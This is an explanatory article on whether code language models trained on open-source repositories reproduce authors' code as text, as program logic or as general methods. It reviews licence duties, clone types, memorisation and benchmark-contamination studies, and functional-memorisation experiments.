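# Whether Language Models Trained on Open-Source Code Reproduce Its Ideas, and What Credit the Authors Are Owed

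## Licences, copying and ideas in software

Language models learn to write code from code that people have written, much of it in public repositories, which are project folders that programmers publish on sites such as GitHub. If the code has an open-source licence, others can usually reuse it as long as they keep the author's name and the licence text with it.

Suppose a programmer asks a language model trained on open-source code for a function that calculates shipping costs from a parcel's weight and destination. The model returns a working function that names no author. The function may be copied word for word from someone's code, contain someone's pricing rules in new wording, or use only techniques that thousands of programmers use, and the programmer cannot tell which by looking at it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo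 and colleagues, 2026) calls it an unfair practice to generate code without acknowledging the original authors, and warns that people who use the result may break a licence without knowing it. Whether this criticism applies to a given answer depends on what the model carried over from its training code and what that code's licence required.

### How a code model learns from public files

Developers begin by collecting very large amounts of text. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of about 10.6 trillion tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) for one recent code model. The corpus includes web pages and mathematics as well as code. The Stack v2, a public collection of source code that several groups have used, holds 32.1 terabytes in more than 600 programming languages, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

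Training repeats the same steps many times. Given a file up to some point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that does come next. The loss is about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01 and about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5. The program then shifts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, by a tiny amount in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

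Some developers also cut a passage out of the middle of a file and train the model to restore it, because programmers often type between existing lines. In a training run on the industrial code dataset *CIDR* (2026), 60% of the documents were rearranged this way and 40% were left in their original order. The model learns to predict the next token in both cases.

Suppose a file in the corpus contains a shipping function, and the model has processed it up to the name of the first zone. If the file continues with the rate 4.20, the update makes 4.20 slightly more probable after similar text, but doesn't record which file the number came from. Millions of later files adjust the same weights, so each weight ends up as the sum of small changes from many authors' code. The finished model has no table that pairs patterns with repositories. Authors' names enter only as more text to predict. If many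 files open with a copyright line, the model learns to produce copyright lines, but the name in such a line is predicted like any other token and may belong to someone who had nothing to do with the code below it.

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA trains its Nemotron models on whole repositories, accepted code changes and commit histories, which record who edited what and when. In the commit histories, the developers mask authors, dates and commit identifiers from the loss, so the model receives them as input but isn't trained to produce them. They do this for an engineering reason, to keep the model from imitating such strings. The developers' own copy of the corpus may still show who wrote each file, which is the starting point for any attempt to trace generated code back to its source.

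### What the licences require

Copyright applies to a program as soon as someone writes it and by default makes sharing it illegal, as the Free Software Foundation Europe, a campaigning organisation, explains in *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026). A licence is the author's permission to share the code on stated terms.

The MIT licence is permissive and among the shortest. *The MIT License*, as published by the Open Source Initiative, allows anyone to use, change, sell and relicense the software. Its only condition is that anyone who passes on the software, or "substantial portions" of it, must include the copyright notice (the line with the year and the holder's name) and the permission text. The licence does not define "substantial".

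The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License Version 3* (2007), or GPL, also requires people who pass on copies to keep the notices intact and include the licence. Anyone who distributes a work based on a GPL program must license the entire work under the GPL. This condition is called copyleft. The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* explains that without it, a middleman could change a free program a little and sell the result as a closed product, and its users would lose the freedom that the first author gave them.

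A company that ships a closed product containing an MIT-licensed function must include the licence notice. If the function is under the GPL, the company may have to release the product's own source code. A company that keeps the program to itself has neither obligation, because both licences apply these conditions only to copies that go to other people.

Several groups that train code models now use only permissively licensed code. Singhal and colleagues do so for every source in their recipe, and *Teaching LLMs a Low-Resource Language* (2026), on a model for the programming language Pharo, restricted its training data to MIT-licensed repositories. This deals with copyleft but not attribution, because a model that reproduces a substantial portion of an MIT-licensed file without its copyright and licence notice still omits the one thing the author required.

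Licence filtering is also less complete than it sounds. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) covered 18 models and found usable documentation of licence filtering for only two model families, LLaMA and StarCoder 2. It could not confirm whether the others were trained on GPL code. *The State of Open Source Licensing in 2026* (2026), by the software analyst firm RedMonk, estimates that 80% or more of the projects on GitHub have no licence. Default copyright applies to these projects, which is why the Pharo researchers excluded such repositories. The Stack v2, by contrast, includes both openly licensed and unlicensed code, which is the reason *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) gives for filtering that collection again. A corpus can therefore exclude every GPL file and still contain a good deal of code whose authors gave no permission to reuse it.

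A few licences require less credit. 0BSD requires no attribution, and zlib requires none in finished products. Both rose in a 2025 ranking by page views, and a commenter on the Open Source Initiative's *Top Open Source licenses in 2025* attributed the rise to AI developers who find it burdensome to credit every component. Page views are weak evidence for this explanation, but it is plausible.

All of these duties rest on copyright, which protects the expression of a program but not the idea behind it. The US statute excludes ideas, procedures, processes and methods of operation from protection, however an author describes or embodies them. The congressional report on the 1976 Copyright Act, which govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights* reprints beside the statute, applied this to software, explaining that copyright protects the programmer's expression but not "the actual processes or methods embodied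 in the program". The Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model instruction for juries in the federal courts of the western United States, gives much the same rule. The GPL stays within this limit because it defines "modify" as copying or adapting a work in a way that needs copyright permission. Someone who learns a technique from a GPL program and uses it in unrelated code owes the program's author nothing under the licence. It is harder to determine how far protection extends beyond the literal text, for instance to a program's structure, and courts apply their own tests to decide this.

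### Text, program logic and general method

"Idea" is too vague a term to measure, so it helps to separate three levels at which a model could reproduce code. *Text* is the code as written, token by token. *Program logic* is what a particular program does, including its specific rules and constants, however it is written. A *general method* is a technique that many programs can use, such as binary search, and is what most people mean by an idea in code.

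Take this invented function from a public repository, written in Python:

```python
# Copyright (c) 2021 A. Author. MIT License.
def shipping_cost(weight_kg, zone):
    rates = {"north": 4.20, "south": 5.75, "islands": 11.30}
    cost = rates[zone] * weight_kg
    if weight_kg > 20:
        cost += 8.50
    return round(cost, 2)
```

It looks up a price per kilogram for the zone, multiplies it by the weight and adds a surcharge of 8.50 for parcels over 20 kilograms. A model that outputs these lines again, with or without the comment at the top, has reproduced the text. The output could also look like this:

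```python
def parcel_fee(kilos, region):
    if region == "islands":
        price = 11.30
    elif region == "south":
        price = 5.75
    elif region == "north":
        price = 4.20
    else:
        raise KeyError(region)
    extra = 8.50 if kilos > 20 else 0
    return round(price * kilos + extra, 2)
```

Almost none of the original lines remain, and a chain of conditions has replaced the table. Yet every parcel costs the same in both versions, including 291.00 for a 25-kilogram parcel to the islands. The new version has the same program logic in different text. If the programmer's request contained the three rates and the surcharge, the match isn't evidence of copying, since anyone working from that request would have arrived at it. If the request mentioned only weight and zone, four prices and a weight limit are unlikely to match by coincidence.

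*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) describes a training function that contained fixed values for particular cities. When prompted with the function's opening, the open model OLMo-3-32B produced the same logic in a completely restructured form.

At the third level, the output might be this:

```python
def shelf_life(product):
    days = {"milk": 7, "bread": 4, "eggs": 28}
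    return days[product]
```

It shares with the shipping function only the technique of keeping values in a table and looking them up by name. Introductory programming courses teach this technique, and A. Author did not invent it.

The boundaries are less sharp than the example makes them look. "Price per kilogram times weight, plus a surcharge for heavy parcels" is more specific than table lookup and less specific than 4.20 and 11.30, and one could argue that it is program logic or that it is general method. Some short functions consist only of a method. A plain binary search has no rates or business rules of its own, so whoever reproduces its logic reproduces only the method.

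### The four types of code clone

Software researchers had terms for copied code long before language models. They call two similar pieces of code clones and sort them into four types, which Gurioli et al. and Meeus et al. both use for generated code.

| Clone type | What differs between the two pieces | In the shipping example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type 1, identical | Only spacing, comments and layout | The same function without its copyright line |
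| Type 2, renamed | Also names, types and literal values | `shipping_cost` becomes `quote`, or 4.20 becomes 3.90 |
| Type 3, edited | Also some added, deleted or changed statements | The same function with a check for negative weights |
| Type 4, same behaviour with different syntax | The way the code is written | `parcel_fee` |

Type 1 belongs to the level of text, and Type 4 to program logic. The types in between do not fit a single level as clearly. A Type 2 clone keeps the logic exactly if only the names differ, but loses the most particular part of it if the rates differ too. `shelf_life` is not in the table because it does not do what the shipping function does, and a shared general method alone does not make a clone.

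The scheme ignores comments, and programmers usually put the copyright notice in a comment at the top of the file, so a copy that omits the author's name still counts as identical. The scheme also classifies code by resemblance, not origin. Two students who have never met can write binary searches that are Type 4 clones of each other, or even Type 2. Showing that a model's output resembles a training file therefore does not show that the file caused it. To test that, researchers have to compare models that did and did not see the file.

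Software also finds some types more easily than others. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, point out that the standard detectors, JPlag and MOSS, are designed to detect the first three types but not Type 4. Both tools look for shared runs of code after discarding layout and names, so they would catch a renamed copy of `shipping_cost` but could easily miss `parcel_fee`.

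### What credit could mean at each level

The established way to credit copied text is to include the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence where the next reader will find them. It is unclear how much text must be copied before this is required. For example, six lines of arithmetic may or may not be a "substantial portion" of a ten-thousand-line repository.

It is unsettled what form credit for program logic should take and who should receive it. A comment linking to the original project would be easy to add if anyone knew which project it was. Gurioli and colleagues limit their tracing system to Types 1 and 2 because a more heavily altered fragment may be a transformation of one source or a generalisation over many, so there may be no single correct source. In the shipping example, the rates would point to one author, but hundreds of people could claim a more common rule, such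 as free delivery above a certain order value. Whether any of them holds a right in it depends on the legal tests for copying beyond the literal text.

Software licences impose no duties on the use of general methods, and programmers who learn table lookup from someone else's repository do not usually credit it. Arguably, the same standard should apply to models. But the cases may differ, because a person who learned a great deal from one project can choose to thank its authors, while a model has no record of whom to thank and a company sells what the model learned. Companies might credit contributors as a group for general methods, for instance by publishing a list of the repositories in a training corpus, though a list with millions of entries would do little for any one contributor.

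## How often models output public code word for word

Text is the easiest of the three levels to check, because software can search two files for the same run of tokens. Verbatim memorisation, in the strict sense, means that a model outputs a passage exactly, or nearly so, because it trained on that passage. Most audits measure only how much output matches public code, whatever the reason. Their results range from about one suggestion in 11,000 to more than half of all outputs. Much of that range comes from differences in what the auditors had the models write and what they counted as a match.

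### Why repeated passages come back whole

To reproduce a passage, a model has to pick the right token every time, so the probability of the whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, it reproduces the passage about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). At 0.99, it reproduces the passage in about 60% of attempts, even though the average loss per token has fallen only from 0.11 to 0.01.

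Each time a passage recurs in the training data, the update lowers the model's loss on it. One appearance is often not enough for the model to memorize the passage, because later updates on other text undo part of the gain. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model of about 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, with ten experiments built into the run. The model's predictions for a batch of text improved sharply right after it processed the batch, but much of that improvement then faded. They also planted answers to test questions in the training data. Four copies raised the model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19.

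Public code is full of repeats. Programmers fork projects (copy a whole repository to develop it separately), paste library files into their own repositories, and put the same licence header at the top of every file. Developers often remove duplicate files before training, but this misses functions pasted into otherwise different files. CodeParrot, a small open model for Python, was trained on data with exact duplicates removed. *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) still found that the snippets most common in its training files tended to be the most common in its output, with a rank correlation of 0.804, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

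Larger models memorize more of the same training data, probably because a model with more weights can fit a rare passage with less effect on its other predictions. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained four sizes of model on the same 33.6 billion tokens of web text, then prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every document. The smallest model produced the next 25 tokens exactly for 76,648 documents, and the largest, about eight times its size, for 175,813.

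### What a match can be

Suppose an audit finds six lines of output that also appear in a public repository. They might be A. Author's `shipping_cost`, with its particular rates, which appears in only one project. They might come from a function that hundreds of projects have copied, often without the original notice. That function still has an author, but the copies the model learned from may carry someone else's name or none. Or they might be boilerplate, such as import statements or the usual lines for opening a file, which any competent programmer would write in much the same way.

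The licence question is serious for both A. Author's function and the pasted one, and equally so, but it is harder to find the right person to credit for the pasted one. For boilerplate there is usually nobody to credit. A raw count of matches combines all three cases.

Liu and colleagues showed that a long exact match doesn't prove that a model trained on that passage verbatim. They took the passages that one of their models could complete, deleted them from the training data, and trained a new model on what was left. The new model still completed up to 40% of them word for word. For every such passage they looked up, the training data still contained near-duplicates, such as versions with slightly different wording. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target passage, about 1% of the completions remained, mostly predictable patterns such as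 counting in Roman numerals. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment inside their own training run, and their model completed 74.4% of the test sequences without having trained on them verbatim.

Both experiments used general text, but their findings probably apply to code at least as strongly, because programmers often copy and lightly edit it. A model could output an author's original function word for word even if it trained only on forks that renamed a variable or changed a comment. The match alone doesn't show how the text reached the model. Deleting one repository from a corpus may therefore do little for its author if edited copies remain.

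Liu and colleagues found no case of what they call creative generalisation, in which a model produces a long, distinctive passage unlike anything in its training data. So a match is still good evidence that some version of the code was in the training data when the code is distinctive, but very weak evidence when it is boilerplate.

### Counts of matching code

GitHub (2021) made one of the earliest counts of reproduced code from a product in daily use. It collected the 453,780 Python suggestions that Copilot, its code-completion assistant, had made to nearly 300 employees in an internal trial by 7 May 2021. The data covered 396 user weeks, meaning calendar weeks in which a given employee used the tool. Albert Ziegler, the GitHub researcher who ran the study, searched for suggestions that overlapped with the training code and sorted them by hand. According to BestHub's *Does GitHub Copilot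 Really Copy-Paste Code?*, 185 remained after he removed those that nearly repeated a suggestion the user had already accepted. He attributed 144 of these to long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, and common solutions to simple tasks. The other 41 amount to about one suggestion in 11,000, or one for every ten user weeks.

Ziegler concluded that Copilot "mostly quotes code everybody quotes", usually at the start of a file (quoted in TechnoLlama, *Is GitHub's Copilot potentially infringing copyright?*). That fits the account of repetition above. However, his count depends on his judgement of what was too ordinary to include, and his subjects were the company's own staff working on their usual projects. Two years later, GitHub (2023) reported, less precisely, that matches occurred in less than 1% of suggestions and weren't spread evenly across uses.

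Yang and colleagues got a very different result when they tested CodeParrot. They generated 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens without a prompt, and counted as memorised any run of at least six lines that also appeared, identically, in the training files. About 57% of the outputs contained at least one such run, and there were 40,125 different runs in total. When they generated 10 million outputs, the number of different runs passed eight million, although each new batch added fewer new ones than the last.

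The content of those snippets matters more than their number. The researchers sorted a random sample of 381 by hand into categories that could overlap. Licence and copyright text appeared in 216 snippets, import statements in 129, method definitions in 39 and conditional statements in 14. Output generated without a prompt tends to look like the top of a file, where programmers put notices and imports. When the model started from the first line of a function, as it would for a programmer at work, the number of snippets with actual code rose from 239 to 304 of 381, and the number with error handling rose from 9 to 32.

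So the passages this model copied most often were the notices that licences require people to keep, though a notice in a model's output may not belong to the code below it. Some training pipelines also remove contact details. StarCoder's developers replaced email addresses in their data with invented ones to protect privacy. Yang and colleagues found a StarCoder output that matched a public file, including its cryptocurrency addresses, except that a placeholder had replaced the email address.

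The comparison with GitHub's count is rough. CodeParrot has 1.5 billion weights and solved under 4% of the problems in a standard programming test on the first attempt, so it was weak even for its time. Its outputs were longer than a typical Copilot suggestion and didn't have to fit into someone's existing file. Ziegler also discarded much of the ordinary material that Yang and colleagues kept.

The LiCoEval benchmark (2024) sits between the two. Its developers first worked out how similar two pieces of code must be before independent creation stops being a plausible explanation, and called code past that threshold "strikingly similar". They then tested 14 language models on programming tasks. Between 0.88% and 2.01% of the outputs were strikingly similar to existing open-source code, and most of the models failed to give accurate licence information for it, especially when the licence was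 copyleft. Of these counts, this one comes closest to the case A. Author would care about, since its threshold is meant to exclude boilerplate. The share is small, but a busy programmer might accept one or two such outputs in a day.

### Extraction when the auditor knows the source

Extraction studies take a passage from the training data, give the model the beginning and check whether it produces the rest. This measures what a model has retained, but gives little indication of how often an ordinary user would see it. In 2024, Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested Python passages they had picked as likely to be extractable. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2025) extended the work to Java and to StarCoder2, whose training data is public.

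One test used 1,000 passages that occur more than three times in The Stack v2 and prompted two sizes of a model to produce the last 50 tokens of each. Given the preceding 100 tokens, the 3-billion-weight version produced the exact ending for 38.9% of the passages and the 15-billion-weight version for 45.5%. Given 250 tokens, the larger version reached 54.9%. These rates apply only to repeated passages and would be far lower for a random sample of files.

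Reproduction rates also vary greatly by content. The 15-billion-weight model completed 81% of the passages that were mainly data, such as dictionaries of fixed values, and 76% of the licence texts, but 35% of ordinary code and 30% of documentation. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had found the same pattern for data in Python. In the shipping example, if enough people had copied the table of rates, it would be the part most likely to be reproduced exactly, and it is also the part that most clearly belongs to one author.

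The most useful part of the study for a single author is the experiment on fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. The researchers fine-tuned StarCoder2 on 20,000 Java files from repositories with strong copyleft licences. StarCoder2's developers had kept these files out of the original training data, so the researchers could also test the model before fine-tuning. Because the dataset was small, they could count how often each passage occurred in it.

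| Copies of the passage in the fine-tuning data | 3B model, before | 3B model, after | 15B model, before | 15B model, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.4% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 23.7% | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 12.2% | 45.1% | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than 3 | 26.3% | 63.1% | 30.0% | 60.9% |

The percentages are the share of passages whose ending the model reproduced exactly, before and after three rounds of fine-tuning. It reproduced less than a tenth of the passages that occurred once, even though the test was designed to elicit them and took place soon after the model had trained on them. For passages that occurred twice, the rate was more than four times as high. Code that nobody has copied therefore seems fairly safe from verbatim reproduction, while code from popular projects is much more exposed.

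The "before" columns measure how much a model can complete without having trained on the files, which Yang's count did not. The amount is considerable. In the group with three copies, 107 of 120 passages that the 3-billion-weight model could already complete were licence texts, which it had presumably learned from thousands of other files. Without this baseline, an auditor would have attributed all 45.1% to memory of the new files.

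Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more likely to leak fine-tuning data. Their figures support this only for passages with more than three copies. In the other three groups, the larger model gained more from fine-tuning, which agrees with the other evidence on model size.

Fine-tuning also made the models less able to reproduce older training data. The share of original Stack v2 passages that the 15-billion-weight model could complete fell from 54.9% to 23.5%. Licence texts had the largest drop, and in the smallest model their rate fell from 69% to 6%. Commercial assistants get much more training after the first stage, so extraction rates from a raw model probably overstate how much the finished product would reproduce. Further training may also remove a licence notice sooner than the data that followed it.

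### Overlap in ordinary use

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, studied how much models copy when nobody is trying to make them copy. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta ordinary writing tasks and measured how much of each answer consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared word for word in a 10-terabyte copy of the public web. The average was between 7% and 15%, depending on the model. About 2.5% of answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

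The tasks asked for prose, so the figures don't transfer directly to code. But explanatory writing produced at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and the longest copied text in the study came from a request for a tutorial on setting up a web server, which is about the closest these tasks come to programming.

The researchers also compared the models with people who wrote on the same kinds of task. Human texts had less overlap, except where the writer had plainly plagiarised, and some of those copies were longer than any the models produced. A string of 50 characters can be an ordinary phrase, so some overlap is expected, but if models wrote the way people do, their rates would be the same. Articles about news from before a model's training ended overlapped with the web almost twice as much as articles about later events, which shows that part of the difference comes from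 memorisation.

### Fixes that models had already seen

Evidence about recent commercial models comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in 2024. Each task comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code as it stood at the time, and passes if its change satisfies tests it cannot see. The original programmer's fix, which serves as the reference solution, has been public all along.

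Models do unusually well on these projects, which suggests familiarity with them. Given only the bug report and not the repository, some could name the file that needed changing in up to 76% of cases, compared with at most 53% for projects outside the benchmark. When they rewrote the faulty function, up to 35% of the five-token sequences matched the reference solution, compared with at most 18% on similar benchmarks. That 18% is a rough guide to how much two solutions to the same problem will overlap anyway.

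In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. Its reasons were that many tests rejected correct solutions and that models had seen the answers (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). To check the second point, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over as many as 15 turns, while another model judged how much they revealed. Each of the three could reproduce the reference fix or specific wording from the task description for some tasks. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate.

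The examples vary in how strongly they show memorisation. GPT-5.2 reproduced a two-line fix to Django, a web framework, that makes a login function stop early if the username or password is missing. The hint it received already mentioned the missing username, and many programmers would write the same two lines. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a condition in Astropy, an astronomy library, together with the comment above it, word for word. Nobody could derive the comment's wording from the bug report, so this is verbatim memorisation. For another Django fix, Gemini 3 Flash gave the corrected pattern for valid usernames, which is a standard correction, but it also gave the exact line numbers of the change.

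Another case involves no copied text. While GPT-5.2 was working on a different Django task, its reasoning included a correct guess that a parameter required by the hidden tests was added around version 4.1. The model had most likely learned this from the release notes, and it helped the model write code that would pass.

Benchmark tasks are a poor sample of public code because people copy them into datasets, discuss them in papers and post solutions, so they appear in training data far more often than the average commit. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of tasks, OpenAI's procedure found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete reference fix word for word.

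### Authors who recognised their own code

The best-known early example is the fast inverse square root from the video game Quake III Arena, a short function that approximates 1/√*x* using an unexplained constant, 0x5f3759df. In July 2021 the programmer Armin Ronacher posted a recording in which Copilot wrote out the function, including the original programmers' comments, and then added a licence notice other than the GPL, which covers the game's source code. The comments leave no doubt that Copilot copied the text. Models are more likely to reproduce passages that are repeated in their training data, and this function appears in a great many repositories and articles. The method is older than the game, so the people who hold the copyright in the code did not invent it.

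Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, writes widely used software for sparse matrices, large tables of numbers that are mostly zero. In October 2022, he reported that Copilot had produced large parts of his code without his name or its licence, even with the setting that blocks matches to public code switched on. Alex Graveley, one of Copilot's creators, replied that the two pieces of code were similar but different. If so, the output was probably an edited copy, or Type 3 clone, which a filter that looks for exact matches could easily miss. Textbooks describe the underlying procedure for swapping a sparse matrix's rows and columns, but Davis's complaint was about his way of writing it. This case therefore also concerns text rather than ideas, though it is closer to the borderline.

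Adafruit, which sells electronics kits and publishes their software as open source, has since tested models on its own code more systematically. AI Productivity's *Adafruit Tests Show LLMs Reproduce Open-Source Code Verbatim at High Rates* reports that Phillip Torrone, Adafruit's managing director, ran 332 probes on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In the most striking result, Qwen2.5 14B reproduced, character for character, 53% of one example script for a small display. That figure is not an average. Companies publish example scripts for customers to paste into their own projects, so the training data probably contains many copies of this one. The test shows that a model can retain the text of a small company's code. The missing credit matters in practice to Adafruit because its name leads people back to its products.

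### Whether code is becoming more alike

A language model can spread the general methods and habits of its training code without matching code from any particular repository. It tends to write what is most probable, which is usually the most common way of doing something. If millions of programmers accept its suggestions, common patterns could crowd out rarer ones. No licence would cover this, and no single author could claim credit for it.

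Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues looked for such an effect in 50 long-lived open-source projects, half in Java and half in Python (*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, 2026). They compared versions from 2021, before ChatGPT, with versions from 2024 and 2026, by which time all the projects showed traces of coding agents. For each function, they found the 20 most similar functions in the same project and scored each pair for similarity in wording and structure and, separately, in behaviour.

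They found no consistent rise. In Java, the scores for wording and structure and one of the two measures of behaviour were significantly lower in both later periods than in 2021. In Python, no scores changed significantly, although the typical scores for 2026 were somewhat higher than those for 2021.

This is weaker evidence against growing similarity than it looks. The researchers describe a concern about different projects making similar choices, but they measured similarity within each project. Fifty projects could all adopt the same style of error handling from the same model while the functions within each became more varied. The 2021 versions also supplied about a million functions, compared with roughly 100,000 new ones for each later period. A function in a larger pool has more chances of a close match, which would make 2021 look more uniform than it was and could hide an increase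 in similarity. The study also had no comparison group of projects that didn't use AI. A direct test would compare new functions that solve the same problem in unrelated projects, with and without AI assistance, and count the distinct solutions.

### Logic that leaves no textual match

All the counts above, from Copilot's 41 suggestions to Adafruit's 53%, depend on shared wording. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses passages the model has altered even slightly. Measures of partial overlap catch some of these. When Salerno and colleagues gave StarCoder2 15B the longest lead-in, it reproduced 54.9% of the endings exactly. Its average partial-overlap score was 79%, so many of the failures were close to the original.

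Partial overlap still compares words, so it could easily miss `parcel_fee`, the rewritten version of `shipping_cost`. Such rewriting is called functional memorisation, and Meeus and colleagues' city example was a case of it in a real model. A model could give A. Author's three rates and surcharge to every user who asked for a shipping function without adding to any of these counts, as long as it wrote them in the form of `parcel_fee`.

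## Comparing models that saw the code with models that did not

A capable model often solves a problem the same way as the programmer whose file it trained on, so matching behaviour alone doesn't show that the model memorised the logic. To distinguish memorisation from skill, Meeus and colleagues gave the same prompt to a second model that had not trained on the function in question, and compared what the two models wrote.

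### The target model and the reference model

The target model has trained on the function and the reference model hasn't, and ideally they would differ in no other way. That would mean retraining a large model for each function, which is too expensive to do for thousands of them. The researchers instead used pairs of existing models, each pair being one model before and after further training on a known dataset.

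Their main pair comes from OLMo-3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers first trained it on a very large general corpus, then on Dolmino, a chosen collection that includes a lot of code, in a shorter stage called midtraining. The reference model is the version before midtraining, and the target model is the version after. The researchers did the same with the smaller OLMo-3-7B and tested both sizes in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go. For Python alone, they added two older pairs: StarCoder-15B with its base model, and CrystalCoder-7B at two successive phases of training.

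Each model received the function's signature (the line with its name, inputs and output type) and up to 250 tokens of the code that came before it in the original file. The model then had to write the rest of the function.

### Three conditions

The researchers counted a training function as functionally memorised if all of these held:

- The target model's version gave the same results as the training function on at least 80% of the test inputs.
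- Its text overlapped little with the training function, with a BLEU score below 0.75. BLEU runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many short runs of tokens two texts share.
- The reference model's version did not reach 80%.

For a training function *f* and a generated function *g*, run on test inputs *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the functional similarity is

*S*(*f*, *g*) = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[*f*(*s*ᵢ) = *g*(*s*ᵢ)]

The bracketed term is 1 when both programs give identical results on an input and 0 otherwise, so *S* is the share of inputs on which they agree. Results include anything a caller could observe, such as error messages, printed text, changed files and requests to other services. By this measure, `parcel_fee` and `shipping_cost` have a similarity of 1.

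The main example is a function that returns a salesperson's commission rate for a given city and sales volume. The version in the training data contained rates for three Bulgarian cities. In Sofia, the rate was 5% on sales up to 500, 7% up to 1,000, 8% up to 10,000 and 12% above that. The prompt contained only the function's signature, which has parameters for the city and sales volume but no place names or numbers.

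The target model wrote a function with the same three cities and sales limits as the training function, and matching rates. The training function stored each rate next to its sales limit and looped through the pairs, while the target model stored only the rates and put the limits in a chain of conditionals. The two functions agreed on 80% of the test inputs, with a BLEU score of 0.26. The reference model made up rates for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston, and its function agreed with the training function on none of the inputs. This example met all three conditions.

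The example only just passes, because one more mismatch among the ten test inputs would have lowered its score to 70%. The target model's version also lacks two checks: the original reports an error for an unknown city or a negative sales volume. The target model's version returns an ordinary rate for a negative volume. For an unknown city, it returns a rate of zero if sales are 500 or less and crashes if they are higher. Mismatches like these are weak evidence about whether the model had retained the table.

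### Choosing functions and testing them

Most functions in public code are too generic to be worth testing this way. The researchers sampled 100,000 functions from each dataset, or took all available functions for Rust and Go, and kept those between 10 and 50 lines long. They then used a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, to identify functions containing rules specific to a real product or company, such as pricing formulas, fraud checks or production settings. They gave it each function in its file and instructed it to look for "internal logic that the owner would reasonably expect to remain confidential", and to reject textbook algorithms, coursework and competition solutions. Between 7% and 10% of the functions passed. The researchers kept 5,000 of these per dataset, except for Rust, which had 2,612, and Go, which had 3,735.

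Running the functions was the harder part, because code from real files depends on other files, databases or websites. When a language model wrote the test inputs in one attempt and the researchers ran each function by itself, they got a usable result for 2.2% of one set of Python functions. This rose to 12.8% when the model also wrote stand-ins for the missing dependencies and had one retry after an error.

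They got much further with a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7. For each function, the agent read the original file, designed about ten inputs to reach every branch, and built stand-ins for whatever was missing, such as a fake database that recorded the queries it received. It was not allowed to look at the generated versions while designing the inputs. It then ran the training function and both generated versions under the same conditions. A result counted only if the training function ran on at least eight inputs, gave at least two different results and executed 80% of its lines. The agent met this standard for 90.2% of the same Python set and about 80% of the Rust functions, taking two to five minutes per function.

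The agents' verdicts are fairly consistent. When the researchers repeated the tests with other models and with OpenAI's Codex agent, the similarity scores correlated at 0.74 or more, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but a different agent would still classify some functions differently.

### How much logic the models reproduced

The table gives the results for OLMo-3-32B. The Python functions come from CraneCode, a collection of filtered and rewritten Python files, and Stack-Edu, a selection of public code with educational value.

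| Code | Functions with a usable test | Target model matched the behaviour | Only the target model matched, in different text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python (CraneCode) | 4,510 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Python (Stack-Edu) | 4,667 | 7.5% | about 3% |
| Java | 4,483 | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| C | 4,526 | 8.1% | 3.4% |
| Rust | 2,086 | 8.0% | 3.4% |
| Go | 3,372 | 4.2% | 1.7% |

The Stack-Edu figure in the last column is an estimate based on the total of 210 such functions across the two Python collections. In every row, the last column is at most half the previous one. The matches left out of the last column are functions that the reference model could also write, or whose text was so close that an ordinary overlap check would have found them.

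Smaller models reproduced less. OLMo-3-7B, which trained on the same data as the larger version, had rates of 0.7–2.8%. StarCoder-15B and CrystalCoder-7B reached 0.3–0.5%, though Meeus and colleagues suggest that these models may write fewer working functions.

In 0.3–1.0% of cases, depending on the dataset, the OLMo-3-32B target model wrote a near-verbatim copy and the reference model didn't. These were mostly different functions from the ones in the last column. A check for textual overlap missed 92.2% of the functions whose behaviour only the target model reproduced. Conversely, 66.9% of the functions with high textual overlap did not behave like the original, because the shared text was boilerplate or documentation, or because the model had changed an important detail. In one case, the target model rebuilt a request to the book site Goodreads almost word for word but replaced the author's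 access key with a variable. Every test failed, although the model had clearly kept the request's structure.

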